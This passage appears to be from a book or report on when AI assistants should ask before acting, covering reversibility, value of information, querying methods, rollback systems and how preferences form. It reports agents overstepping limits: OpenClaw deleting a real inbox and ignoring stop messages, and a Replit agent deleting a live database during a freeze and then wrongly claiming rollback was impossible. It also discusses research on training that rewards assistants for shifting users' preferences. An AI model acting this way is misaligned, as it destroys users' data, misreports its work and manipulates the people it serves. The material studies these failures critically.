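Reading a private file may be one of the hardest actions in the table to reverse, although it looks safer than all the others except writing a draft. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists what a complete rollback has to clean up inside the agent, including the conversation, the saved session history, the long-term memory and the server that runs the model. The user has little reason to ask for this cleanup, because reading the file leaves no visible trace.

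Restoring something can also become harder, or come too late, if nobody notices the problem soon enough. A draft the user needed for a meeting on Tuesday is not much help if it is restored on Wednesday.

### The folder with a trash

So far, the wide clean-up has deleted the old drafts for good. Suppose it moves them to the trash instead, and restoring them costs the user 2 units. A user who wanted to keep the drafts and notices in time ends up with a utility of 10 − 2 = 8. If they don't notice before the trash empties, the utility is still −40. Let r be the probability that they notice in time:

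wide clean-up with a trash = 0.8 × (8r − 40(1 − r)) + 0.2 × 10 = 38.4r − 30

Even if r is 1, this is only 8.4, less than the 8.8 from the narrow clean-up. At these odds, four in five users would have to restore their drafts, so the assistant should leave the drafts alone however reliable the trash is.

The trash makes more difference when p, the assistant's probability that the user wants the drafts gone, is higher. Asking first is worth 9 whatever p is.

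| Chance that the user notices in time (r) | Wide clean-up when p = 0.2 | Wide clean-up beats asking when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −30 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | −10.8 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.85 |
| 0.95 | 6.5 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 8.4 | 0.50 |

Most of the benefit comes from the last few percentage points of r. A trash folder that only half of users would check in time is hardly better than none, because the other half still lose their work.

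The time limit matters for the same reason. Someone with a 20% chance of opening an old draft in any week has a 59% chance of finding the drafts missing within four weeks, and that chance takes 14 weeks to reach 95%. If the trash empties after 30 days, the assistant can't rely on users to notice the change in time, so it has to tell them which drafts it moved and when they will be deleted.

If the user is sure to notice everything, doing the narrow clean-up first is even better than asking. The wide clean-up is better than starting with the narrow one only when p is above two-thirds.

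### What the assistant might learn by waiting

An irreversible action also limits how the assistant can use what it learns later, a drawback that the expected utilities so far have left out. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop an area of wild land when its future value as wilderness is uncertain. A planner who preserves the land can still develop it later, but can't easily turn it back into wilderness once it is developed. If the planner expects to learn more in the meantime, a simple comparison of expected benefits favours development too much. Claude Henry independently reached a similar conclusion that year and called it the "irreversibility effect".

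Arrow and Fisher called the missing amount *quasi-option value*:

quasi-option value = (value of waiting, then choosing with the new information) − (value of waiting, then choosing with today's belief)

An action that closes off choices should carry this amount as an extra charge.

Suppose the folder has no trash, the user is away for a week, and the assistant is 90% sure that they want the drafts gone. Deleting the drafts now is worth 5 and leaving them is worth 4.6, so the assistant would delete them. But suppose that when the user returns, they will either close the project or start working on the drafts again, which will show what they want. The assistant could remove the temporary files now and deal with the drafts then. If waiting makes deletion worth 1 unit less to a user who wanted the drafts gone, this plan is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1.

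Without the new information, waiting would be worth 4.6, so the quasi-option value is 9.1 − 4.6 = 4.5. Subtracting this from the deletion's value of 5 leaves 0.5, which is less than 4.6, so the assistant should wait. Waiting is better even if the user's return has only a 9% chance of revealing the answer.

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) similarly argues that when an agent works in many steps, an early irreversible action limits which corrections are possible later. Any estimate of the action's harm therefore has to include everything that follows from it.

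The charge for closing off choices is zero if no new information is coming, or if the information would not change what the assistant does. Waiting can close off choices too, as when a cheap fare sells out, and the assistant then has to count what is lost by waiting as well as by acting. A recoverable action can be better than either waiting or acting irreversibly. If the drafts can be moved to a trash folder and the user is sure to notice, moving them straight away is worth 9.8 when p is 0.9, because the user gets a clean folder now and can still object.

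### Which side effects are worth asking about

The folder example has one uncertain side effect, but a bigger task may have dozens, and asking about all of them would exhaust the user. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) proposes a way to pick out the few that matter.

They describe the world as a list of features, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean, and sort them into three groups. The agent may change *free* features, must never change *locked* ones, and doesn't know whether it may change *unknown* ones. It treats every unknown feature as locked until the user says otherwise. The best plan that changes only free features is called the *safely-optimal* plan. In the folder example, this is the narrow clean-up.

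In the main example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The shortest route crosses a carpet and would dirty it. The robot could instead go through an open door, push one of two boxes out of the way and open a second door, but the boxes may contain something fragile. It could also walk around the boxes, which takes longer and still requires opening the second door. The values below and the long detour that changes nothing are invented for illustration.

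| Plan | Unknown features it changes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the carpet | Carpet | 10 |
| Move box 1 | Box 1, door 2 | 8 |
| Move box 2 | Box 2, door 2 | 7 |
| Walk around the boxes | Door 2 | 5 |
| Take the long detour | None | 1 |

The building also has a third box and a third door. To find which features are worth asking about, the robot first works out its best plan if it could change anything. That plan crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant. The robot then supposes that the carpet is locked and plans again, which adds box 1 and door 2 to the relevant features. Locking box 1 as well adds box 2. The robot continues until no combination of locked features produces a plan that changes anything new. The third box and third door never appear in these plans, so no answer about them could affect what the robot does. The four relevant features have 16 combinations, but the robot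 has to plan for only 5.

### The best question when the robot can ask only once

Even the relevant features may be too many to ask about. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the agent interrupt the user once, with a question about at most k features. They choose the question by minimax regret, the rule of keeping the largest possible loss as small as possible:

regret of question Q = the largest, over rival questions Q′ and possible sets of free features, of (value of the best plan after Q′ − value of the best plan after Q)

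If the robot can ask about only one feature, it should ask about the carpet. This has a regret of at most 4, which occurs if the carpet is locked and door 2 is free, because asking about the door would have led to a plan worth 5 instead of 1. Asking about door 2 can have a regret of 9, because the carpet might be the only free feature. Asking only about a box is useless, since moving a box helps only if the robot can also open the door.

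If the robot can ask about two features, it should ask about the carpet and door 2. Its largest possible regret is then 3, when the carpet is locked but box 1 and door 2 are free. In that case the robot would walk around the boxes for a value of 5 when it could have had 8.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 simulated layouts of a 6 × 6 grid with ten carpets, any of which might be off limits. Their algorithm found the same questions as an exhaustive search, but much faster. A simpler method that added features to the question one by one did nearly as well on short questions but fell further behind on longer ones. Choosing carefully mattered most when many features were relevant and the robot could ask about only some of them. When it could ask about almost all of them, random questions also worked well.

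The researchers also considered doors that the robot may open as long as it closes them before finishing. With the simpler method, the robot used part of its question to ask whether it could leave door 2 open. With the researchers' own method, it asked about the carpet instead, because closing a door takes only one extra step. Permission to leave a side effect in place is worth little when the effect is easy to undo, so the assistant should save its questions for effects that are harder to reverse.

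But closing a door does not always undo the effects of opening it. Zhang and colleagues mention that a cat may escape through the open door. The robot in their model would count the action as undone once the door was closed, even if the cat had gone, unless someone had also listed the cat as a feature.

The method depends on a complete list of features, and the user has to understand each one. It also ignores how likely the user is to object, so an assistant that was 99% sure the user wanted the drafts gone would still have to ask. Asking wastes a little of the user's time if the 99% is accurate, but saves the drafts if the assistant is overconfident.

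### When no safe plan is known

The 2018 method starts from a plan that the agent knows is safe, but for some tasks every plan changes something the user might care about. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, let the agent ask about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that there isn't one, in which case it stops and tells the user. The agent has a probability that each feature is free to change, and tries to ask as few questions as possible.

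In one of their examples, the robot has two routes. Both change feature 1, and each also changes one other feature, feature 2 on one route and feature 3 on the other. Feature 1 has a 50% chance of being free, and the other two have a 60% chance each. The obvious method is to pick the most promising route and ask first about the feature on it that is most likely to be free, which is feature 2 or 3. This takes 2.24 questions on average. Asking about feature 1 first takes 1.7, because a "no" rules out both routes.

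The best order of questions depends on the probabilities. If feature 1 is 90% likely to be free and the others only 10%, there is probably no safe route. Asking about features 2 and 3 first is the quickest way to prove this, taking 2.09 questions on average, compared with 2.71 when starting with feature 1.

Finding the perfect order requires a lot of computation, about 41 seconds per question in a grid with 14 carpets. Zhang and colleagues' two faster methods estimate how much each answer would help find a safe plan or rule one out, and both came close to the perfect order. An assistant with a long task could use the same idea by asking early about anything that all its plans depend on, such as whether it may edit a shared calendar.

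### Asking a mentor when mistakes are permanent

Zhang and colleagues' robot knows what each action will do and is unsure only about what the user will accept. An agent in unfamiliar surroundings may not know what its actions will do either. Most learning algorithms try everything, on the assumption that they can recover from any mistake. That doesn't work if one of two untried doors leads to a permanently good outcome and the other to a permanently bad one. An agent that can learn only by opening them can't do better than guess.

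In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) give the agent a mentor who can show it what to do in the current situation. They use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, even small-scale harm. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each step, so small risks build up. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps.

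The first result is that, in general, an agent must either keep asking the mentor at a steady rate forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always avoid one. The second is that the agent can escape this dilemma if the mentor's way of choosing actions is simple enough to learn. In that case, as the task gets longer, the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks towards zero, and so does the extra risk from using the agent instead of the mentor.

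Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to agents that also have to do useful work. The main assumption is *local generalization*, which means that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one:

loss from reusing the mentor's action ≤ L × (distance between the two situations)

L sets how quickly the mentor's advice becomes unreliable as situations differ from the one in which it was given. At each step, the agent works out which action it would take and finds the most similar situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor. It also asks at random now and then to keep learning.

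Plaut and colleagues prove that over T steps, both the number of questions the agent asks and the reward it loses compared with its mentor grow more slowly than T. So in the long run, the agent does almost as well as its mentor and rarely needs help. They believe this is the first such guarantee for an agent that can't start again and may never see the same situation twice.

The guarantee takes effect very slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on questions over T steps grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). When n is 1, the agent must run for about 10,000 times as many steps before the bound guarantees that it asks a tenth as often. When n is 10, it must run for about 10²² times as many. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that the agent starts with no knowledge. Some initial data could help considerably, and a language model already has plenty of data.

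Knowing when a situation is unfamiliar is harder. The proof assumes that the agent measures distances perfectly, but Plaut and colleagues say that detecting unfamiliar situations reliably is still an open problem. The mentor must also be available and follow a consistent policy, unlike the testers who approved more dangerous commands as they grew tired of prompts. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

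Even so, its rule of asking when a situation is unfamiliar is useful. The probabilities in a value-of-information calculation are least reliable in situations unlike any the agent has seen, and the rule gives some protection against errors in them.

### Dry runs and copies

Current agents use several methods to see the effects of an action before it becomes permanent. One is a dry run, in which the agent predicts or simulates the result. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) describes an agent that imagines the page it would see after clicking "Purchase" and changes its plan if the page shows an unexpected charge. Imagining the page doesn't spend the user's money, but the agent can miss any charge that its model of the website leaves out.

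*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a more elaborate version for an agent that responds to cyberattacks. The agent first runs each command in a copy of the company's network, which can reveal, for example, that the command would cut off the only working server of a certain kind. On its own, the agent may take only actions the system classes as reversible, such as isolating an email or ending someone's session. A person must approve anything permanent, such as wiping data. For each action, the agent must also write a script that an analyst can run with one click to reverse it.

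Calling an action "reversible" can obscure some of the harm it does. Someone whose session has ended can log in again, but may have lost unsaved work. Asking the four questions would reveal this, since the script restores access to the account but not the lost work.

Another method is to let the agent work on a copy and hold back everything that would reach the outside world. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a system that makes file changes in a shadow copy and puts messages and other outgoing actions in an outbox. When the task is finished, the system checks all the changes and actions together, then either carries them all out or discards them all.

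Checking the whole task can reveal problems that checking each step separately would miss. In Chen and colleagues' example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable, but together they could leak the key. The researchers tested 45 such risky tasks, and without protection the agent broke the rules in all of them. Existing types of defence caught 14 in time, while Cordon caught all 45. Undoing the local changes took about four milliseconds.

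These tests mostly show that Cordon can enforce rules. Such a system couldn't learn from the folder's files whether the user still wants the old drafts. But the outbox gives the assistant a good opportunity to ask, because it can show the user a finished result that hasn't yet affected anything. In the folder example, the user could look at the tidied copy and see which drafts were missing. That would take more attention than answering a question, and some users would approve the copy without looking.

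### Where undo fails

Restoring an agent to an earlier state doesn't undo the effects its actions have already had outside the computer. *Parallax* (2026), which proposes saving the state before every destructive action, acknowledges that this may not help with sent emails or other companies' services, and recommends human approval for such irreversible actions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several recovery systems and finds that with all of them, someone still has to sort out effects that have already reached outside services.

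An incomplete undo can be worse than no undo at all. If an agent makes a payment and is then restored to an earlier state, it has no record of having paid and may pay again with a new reference number, which the bank accepts as a separate transaction. *ACRFence* (2026) found problems with repeated or leftover effects across 12 major agent frameworks, none of which guaranteed that an action would happen exactly once. Users of the code editor Cursor reported that undoing one agent's work also reverted the work of unrelated agents.

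Rewinding the conversation does not undo the agent's file changes. Only 27 of the 435 works covered by *Always-On Agents* provide any way to roll back.

Undoing the action is also not enough if the agent then repeats the mistake. *AquaMend* (2026) tested ways for robots to recover after acting on a false belief. A method that only rolled back the robot's actions succeeded in 20% of cases, compared with 80% for starting over, probably because the robot still held the false belief after the rollback. AquaMend has the robot recheck its belief before deciding what to undo, and call for help if the correction would require undoing an irreversible action.

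*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a method that restores the earlier state but keeps a note of what the agent learned from the failed attempt. This helps only if the note is right. In one failed test, the agent blamed the wrong cause and kept that explanation in memory after restoring a good state. If a user takes their drafts out of the trash, the assistant should remember that the user wanted those drafts, but be slow to conclude that the user wants to keep every old file. If the assistant reads a private file by mistake, however, it needs to discard what it learned.

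### A test inbox and a real one

In February 2026, an AI agent called OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks before it deleted her entire real inbox. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

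Yue had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete but take no action until she said so. According to her posts, which the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced, the real inbox was so big that it triggered *compaction*, in which the agent's software shortens a long conversation to fit in the model's working memory. The shortened version left out her instruction.

Trying the agent on a test inbox was a sensible reversible experiment, but the test inbox was smaller than the real one. Weeks of success were good evidence that the agent could handle small inboxes, but almost no evidence that it could handle one large enough to trigger compaction. A rule to ask in unfamiliar situations might have helped, but only if the agent treated a larger inbox as unfamiliar. A more reliable safeguard would be to keep the instruction where compaction could not remove it, in software outside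 the conversation that blocks deletions until the user approves them.

Yue also noticed within minutes. She sent several messages telling the agent to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer to stop it. Noticing in time helps only if the user can also intervene. The agent's commands referred to moving emails to the trash, so she may have been able to recover them, though neither Goldman nor Willison says whether she did.

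### A deletion that someone could undo after all

The opposite mistake is to believe an action is permanent when it isn't. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an AI programming agent from Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The agent did this during a freeze meant to prevent any changes, and despite instructions not to proceed without approval.

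The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes. If Lemkin had accepted the agent's answer, he would have lost the data permanently.

Both this agent and Yue's went ahead against explicit instructions rather than weighing up whether to ask, so the two cases are better evidence about safeguards than about how agents choose between asking and acting. Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and starting work on a planning-only mode.

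The Replit case also shows that an agent's description of its own undo feature can be wrong. An assistant could also make the opposite mistake and treat a permanent deletion as a reversible experiment because it wrongly believes it can restore the file. Before relying on a trash folder or a backup, it should test it on something unimportant, for example by deleting a file it has just created and trying to restore it.

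## Users who do not yet know what they want

An action that is easy to undo can still change what the user wants. After a week's trial of a separate newsletter folder, for example, the user can move the newsletters back to the inbox in seconds, but may have lost the habit of reading them.

The calculations so far have treated the intent θ as a fixed fact that the user knows and can report. That is reasonable for the old drafts, since most people know whether they want to keep their own files, but less so when someone is planning a holiday in an unfamiliar city or choosing a tone for a difficult email. They may form a preference only when the assistant asks, or find out what they like only by trying things. The assistant's own actions may also change what they want.

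### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

If people reported preferences they already had, two fair ways of asking would give the same answer. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) tested this with 173 students and pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The bolder bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The average payoffs were almost identical, at $3.95 and $3.94.

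The students saw pairs of bets, one safer and one bolder, and chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket for each bet. Someone who prefers a bet should ask more for it, but 127 students (73%) put a higher price on the bolder bet every time they had chosen the safer one. Few put a higher price on the safer bet after choosing the bolder one. The students rated their preferences just as strong when their choices and prices conflicted as when the two agreed, so they were not indifferent between the bets.

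Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, so they give the odds more weight.

In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) repeated the experiment with 44 players who bet their own money in a Las Vegas casino, and the effect persisted. The table shows the number of each response to the favourable bets.

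| | Priced the safer bet higher | Priced the bolder bet higher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | 44 | 185 | 229 |
| Chose the bolder bet | 25 | 230 | 255 |

Without any other information, an assistant predicting which bet a player will choose should give the bolder bet a probability of 255 ÷ 484, or 53%. Learning that the player priced the bolder bet higher should raise that probability only to 230 ÷ 415, or 55%. An assistant that treated the higher price as a reliable sign of the player's choice would wrongly be nearly certain that the player would choose the bolder bet.

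Asking a question again in the same way doesn't reveal that the answer depends on how the question is asked. In an interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, a student had chosen the safer of two bets all three times but had priced the riskier one higher all three times. He said he was satisfied with his answers.

### How to read an answer

Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, concludes that people often construct their preferences while answering. Economists tried for years to eliminate preference reversals, in which people choose one option but put a higher price on another. They tried bigger stakes and clearer instructions, but succeeded only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. In one study Slovic reviews, about 90% of the reversals came from the difference between choosing and pricing, and only 10% from circular preferences.

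However, people do not make up their preferences entirely on the spot. In *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, Loomes and Pogrebna (2015) inferred the value of each bet from people's repeated choices, and the reversals largely disappeared. The same people still showed strong reversals when they had to state a price. Their choices varied somewhat from one occasion to the next, but their underlying preferences were fairly consistent.

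An assistant that updates by Bayes' rule should therefore treat the probability of an answer e as depending on the question q as well as the intent θ, replacing P(e | θ) with P(e | θ, q). It should also ask about the same choice it has to make. If it will book one of two flights, it should show the user both and ask which they prefer, not how much they would pay to avoid a layover.

Even a user's choice between options depends on how the assistant presents them. The book *The Construction of Preference* (2006), which shares its title with Slovic's paper, notes that people are far more likely to accept a medical procedure if they hear that 90% of patients are alive after five years than if they hear that 10% are dead. Adding an option can also change the choice. Shoppers who would take a small television over a medium one may switch to the medium one when the store adds a large one. Similarly,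 an assistant that adds an extravagant third hotel to a list may change which of the other two the user picks.

A user's answer may also stop being accurate soon after they give it. Simon et al. (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision, then returned to their starting point within a week, and in one experiment within 15 minutes. An assistant with a long-term memory should therefore record "chose the direct flight on this trip" and wait for several such choices before recording "prefers direct flights".

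### Helping someone who is still learning

Some people have a lasting preference but haven't discovered it yet. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how a machine could help them. The multi-armed bandit is a standard problem in which a player chooses among several slot machine levers, each with an unknown payout rate. The player has to balance trying new levers against pulling the best one found so far.

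In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

1. The person suggests an option, based on how the options have turned out so far.
2. The machine sees the suggestion and picks an option, which may be a different one.
3. The person experiences the result. The machine never sees it.

In one kind of assistance game, neither the machine nor the person knows the goal at the start. The machine has to infer what the person likes from suggestions the person makes while still finding that out themselves.

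Suppose someone travels regularly between two cities. Flying is always worth 6 to them. The train is worth 9 on four trips in five and 2 on the rest, an average of 7.6. If their first train journey is a bad one, they will go back to asking for flights. They might still try the train occasionally, and after two good journeys, their train trips would average 6.7 and they would switch. But an assistant that assumes they already know what they like would treat those occasional train requests as slips and book the usual flight. The user would never learn that the train is better on average, and would keep losing an average of 1.6 per trip.

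Chan and colleagues prove that a person and a machine can settle permanently on the worse option if the person always suggests whatever has done best so far and the machine always picks whatever the person has suggested most often.

They then trained machines to help simulated people over 50 rounds, with four options that gave a reward of either 0 or 1 each time. The table shows how much the help changed the total reward, compared with no help.

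| How the simulated person chooses | Machine has the right model of the person | Machine assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Best option so far, with occasional random tries | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Same option after a win, another after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Options that look promising or uncertain, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
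| Close to the best possible learning strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

When the assistant assumed that the person already knew what they wanted, its help was worse than no help for four of the five kinds of learner. Even with the right model of the person, the assistant slightly hurt the near-perfect learner, who needed no help, because its training was only approximate.

The person who switched after every loss was a poor learner alone but the easiest to help, because the assistant could always tell from their next suggestion whether the last result had been good. In general, the more a person's choices revealed about the best option, the better the person and assistant did together. A user who complains promptly about a bad train journey may therefore be easier to help than one who quietly weighs the evidence.

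In a variant where the machine went first and could either act or let the person choose, it learned to try all the options so that the person could experience them, then watch what they chose, then stick with its estimate of their favourite. Machines trained on people who already knew their preferences did not explore the options first.

A designer who doesn't know how users learn could start by training the machine to help the kind of user in the table's top row. A machine trained this way also helped every other kind of user, including those who already knew what they liked, except the near-perfect learner.

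The model is very simple. The options never change, every person is simulated, and Chan and colleagues used a trained neural network to find good strategies. This leaves open how an assistant could recognise that a real user is still learning. Few researchers have built on the model, and developers came to train language models on people's ratings without explicitly modelling what the raters were unsure about. Still, the results show that treating a learner's choices as settled preferences can do harm.

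### The traveller who does not know her type

A user can also know what they like in particular cases without knowing the general pattern of their preferences. In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) describe a traveller who asks a language model to plan a visit to a city. Visitors tend to prefer either museums and historical sites or restaurants and cafes. She doesn't know the city, so she can't say which type of visitor she is. The model can ask whether she would prefer a particular museum or a particular cafe, then infer her other preferences from what similar visitors like.

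In their mathematical version, a plan involves n either/or choices. Each traveller belongs to one of two types with opposite tastes, but any single preference has a probability p of departing from the type. The assistant asks about k of the choices and guesses the others. If it guesses B of them wrong, then:

utility = n − k − B

Each question thus costs as much as one wrong guess. For a plan with ten choices, the formula gives these averages:

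| Share of travellers in the larger group | Chance that a preference departs from the type (p) | No questions | One question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| 50% | 40% | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| 90% | 10% | 8.2 | 7.4 |

Asking one question is valuable when the two types are equally common and people usually choose as their type does, because the assistant can predict nine other answers from one. If people often depart from their type, the answer predicts too little to justify asking. If nine in ten travellers like museums, the assistant does best on average by planning for museums without asking. But it then gets only about one choice in ten right for travellers of the other type, compared with nine in ten for the majority.

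Park and colleagues found the same tension in data on how 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. When each question counted as 0.3 of a wrong guess, asking fewer than three brought no benefit on average, and asking four was best. Giving more weight to the people with the worst results raised the best number to nine and, with still more weight, to all ten.

The model assumes that the traveller can answer every specific question correctly, so it doesn't cover someone whose answer depends on how the assistant asks, or who has to visit a museum to find out whether they enjoy it.

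### When a sample works better than a question

Some people can recognise what they want but not describe it. Park and colleagues suggest that someone who can't say whether an email should be "polite" may be able to say whether it should open with a greeting, and that someone who can't describe an image may be able to react to examples. They don't test whether showing samples works better than asking questions.

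Suppose two styles of email are equally likely to suit the user. The right one has a utility of 10 and the wrong one 4, so guessing has an expected utility of 7. Asking "formal or friendly?" reduces utility by 0.5, and only 65% of people name the style they will like when they see it, so the expected utility is 7.4. Showing two short drafts reduces utility by 1, but 90% pick the style that suits them, so the expected utility is 8.4. Showing drafts is better than asking if it improves accuracy by more than about 8 percentage points, which offsets the extra reduction of 0.5.

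Samples therefore suit matters of taste, where the assistant can produce them with little effort and the user can judge them at a glance. The news-recommendation experiment by Handa and colleagues also suggests this, since people's rankings of article features poorly predicted which articles they picked. A question is better when the user already has a definite answer, such as a deadline or the recipient's name. A trial is better for something the user will have to keep using, such as a new way of sorting email, because they can't judge it at a glance.

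### Why an assistant might change what the user wants

Trials and samples can change a preference as well as reveal it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, argue that common ways of training AI systems can reward such changes. Their argument has five premises:

1. People's preferences change, and an assistant's actions can affect how.
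2. Training scores the assistant on how satisfied the user is at each moment, judged by the preferences they have at that moment.
3. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, so a user who held them would give higher scores.
4. The assistant can lead the user to adopt those preferences, and the higher scores afterwards outweigh whatever it loses along the way.
5. Training finds the behaviour with the highest total score.

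Training will therefore produce an assistant that shifts the user's preferences, even if the user would have objected at the start. This can happen without any intent to manipulate.

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one at +100, so the total is positive by the third step. Carroll and colleagues also consider a simple case in which a person can move from one set of preferences to another but not back. They prove that if the average score is higher after the change, the best policy over a long enough period is always to cause the change.

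Premises 4 and 5 are the easiest to dispute. A real system may never discover a slow method of persuasion, and one trained only on immediate results has no reason to use it. But training only on immediate results has its own problem, because tricks like clickbait work at once while the loss of trust comes later. The examples are also invented, so they prove that the incentive can exist but not how often it does. Carroll and colleagues point to flattery by language models as behaviour that fits the argument.

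### Leading questions and persuasive trials

A clarifying question can have the same effect as Bob's recommendations. Suppose 60% of users want a thorough report, which the assistant writes only moderately well, for a utility of 6. The other 40% want a short summary, which it writes well, for a utility of 9. After a neutral question, the average utility is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 9 = 7.2.

Now suppose the assistant asks "A short summary is probably enough, isn't it?" and persuades half of the people who wanted a thorough report. The average satisfaction afterwards is 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 9 = 8.1. But the persuaded users received something worth perhaps 3 by their original standards, which makes the average 0.3 × 6 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.3. Training on satisfaction would favour the leading question, although it served people worse by those standards.

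Trial actions carry a similar risk. If the email assistant hides the newsletters for a week and the user stops missing them, the trial may have produced the preference it was meant to detect. The user's contentment is then weak evidence that they wanted the folder before the trial. The outcome may still be good if they had been wasting an hour a day on newsletters, but judging that requires choosing which of their preferences should count.

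### Which preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find a difficulty with each.

| What the assistant tries to satisfy | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| The user's preferences at each moment | Rewards shifting them towards ones that are easier to satisfy |
| Their final preferences | Ignores all earlier objections, so it rewards shifting even more |
| Their initial preferences | Can hold people to goals they have outgrown |
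| The preferences they would have developed without the assistant | Gives up on helping them develop better ones, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Their preferences at each moment, with a ban on altering how those develop | May permit little beyond doing nothing |
| Their immediate satisfaction only | Still rewards quick tricks, and prevents useful planning |
| One "correct" set, such as what they would want if free of biases | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
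| Whatever all their possible preferences favour over doing nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Following a user's initial preferences can harm the user, even though it seems the obvious way to prevent manipulation. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that followed his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

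Appealing to what Derek would want if he were fully informed doesn't settle which preferences to satisfy either. Someone has to decide whether the ambitious Derek or the disillusioned one sees his life more clearly, and satisfying the chosen preferences may still change him into someone who rejects them.

Under the most cautious standard, in the table's bottom row, an assistant may influence someone only if the result is at least as good as if it had done nothing, judged by every set of preferences that person could come to hold. Teaching a willing student would often meet this standard, but turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist would not.

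These standards mostly give the same result for a short task, such as tidying a folder, because few people change their values in that time. They give different results for an assistant that someone uses every day for years.

### When a trial needs the user's agreement

A request gives permission for some trial actions. Someone who asks for a tidier folder expects the assistant to delete temporary files, and the assistant can learn from their reaction without asking a separate question. The assistant has more reason to ask first when it would be acting mainly to learn, because the user would then bear the effects of an experiment they didn't request.

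An assistant needs the user's agreement to override their choice, even when doing so is likely to help. In the main version of Chan and colleagues' model, a traveller who asks for a flight could receive a train ticket. The machine doesn't need that much power to help. Three of the four imperfect kinds of learner still benefited when the machine and the person took turns, or when the machine went first and could leave the choice to the person. An assistant for real users can instead suggest the train and let the user decide.

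An experiment can still work when people know about it. The casino players were volunteers who knew that the game was research and could stop at any time, and they still reversed their preferences. An assistant could ask once whether it may occasionally try a different arrangement. If the burden of that question is 1 and it covers 20 trials, it adds only 0.05 to the burden of each. The assistant should still say when a trial starts and how to end it, because users can't withdraw from a trial they don't know about.

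Approval afterwards is a poor substitute for prior agreement. Bob the conspiracy theorist would approve of what the system had done to him, and he wouldn't use an option to withdraw. If a trial could change someone's political views, health habits or relationships, the assistant should therefore get their agreement to that particular kind of influence first, or not run the trial.

Users may also come to regret being held to something they agreed to in advance. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that and order fast food. Their model can't directly represent what people want to happen to their own preferences, but an assistant can ask about this. When Alice first asks for help, her assistant could ask whether she would want it to refuse such a request, remind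 her of her goal or place the order, and how she could cancel the arrangement if she came to regret it.

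## Whether today's agents ask at the right times

A question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the assistant does. To test whether agents follow this rule, researchers need tasks in which they know what every missing fact is worth. *From Questions to Decisions* provides 43 such tasks in a benchmark called Ask2Decide, released in November 2026. They include routing vans, scheduling nurses and finding the most profitable recipe for a batch of sweets.

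### How a solver prices a missing fact

The agent gets a short request and the organisation's records, which are incomplete or out of date. An "operator", played by a person or a language model, has the missing facts. The agent can question the operator, use a solver (software that finds the best plan for a fully stated problem) and submit a plan. If the operator rejects the plan, the agent can revise it up to twice, but it knows that only its first plan counts.

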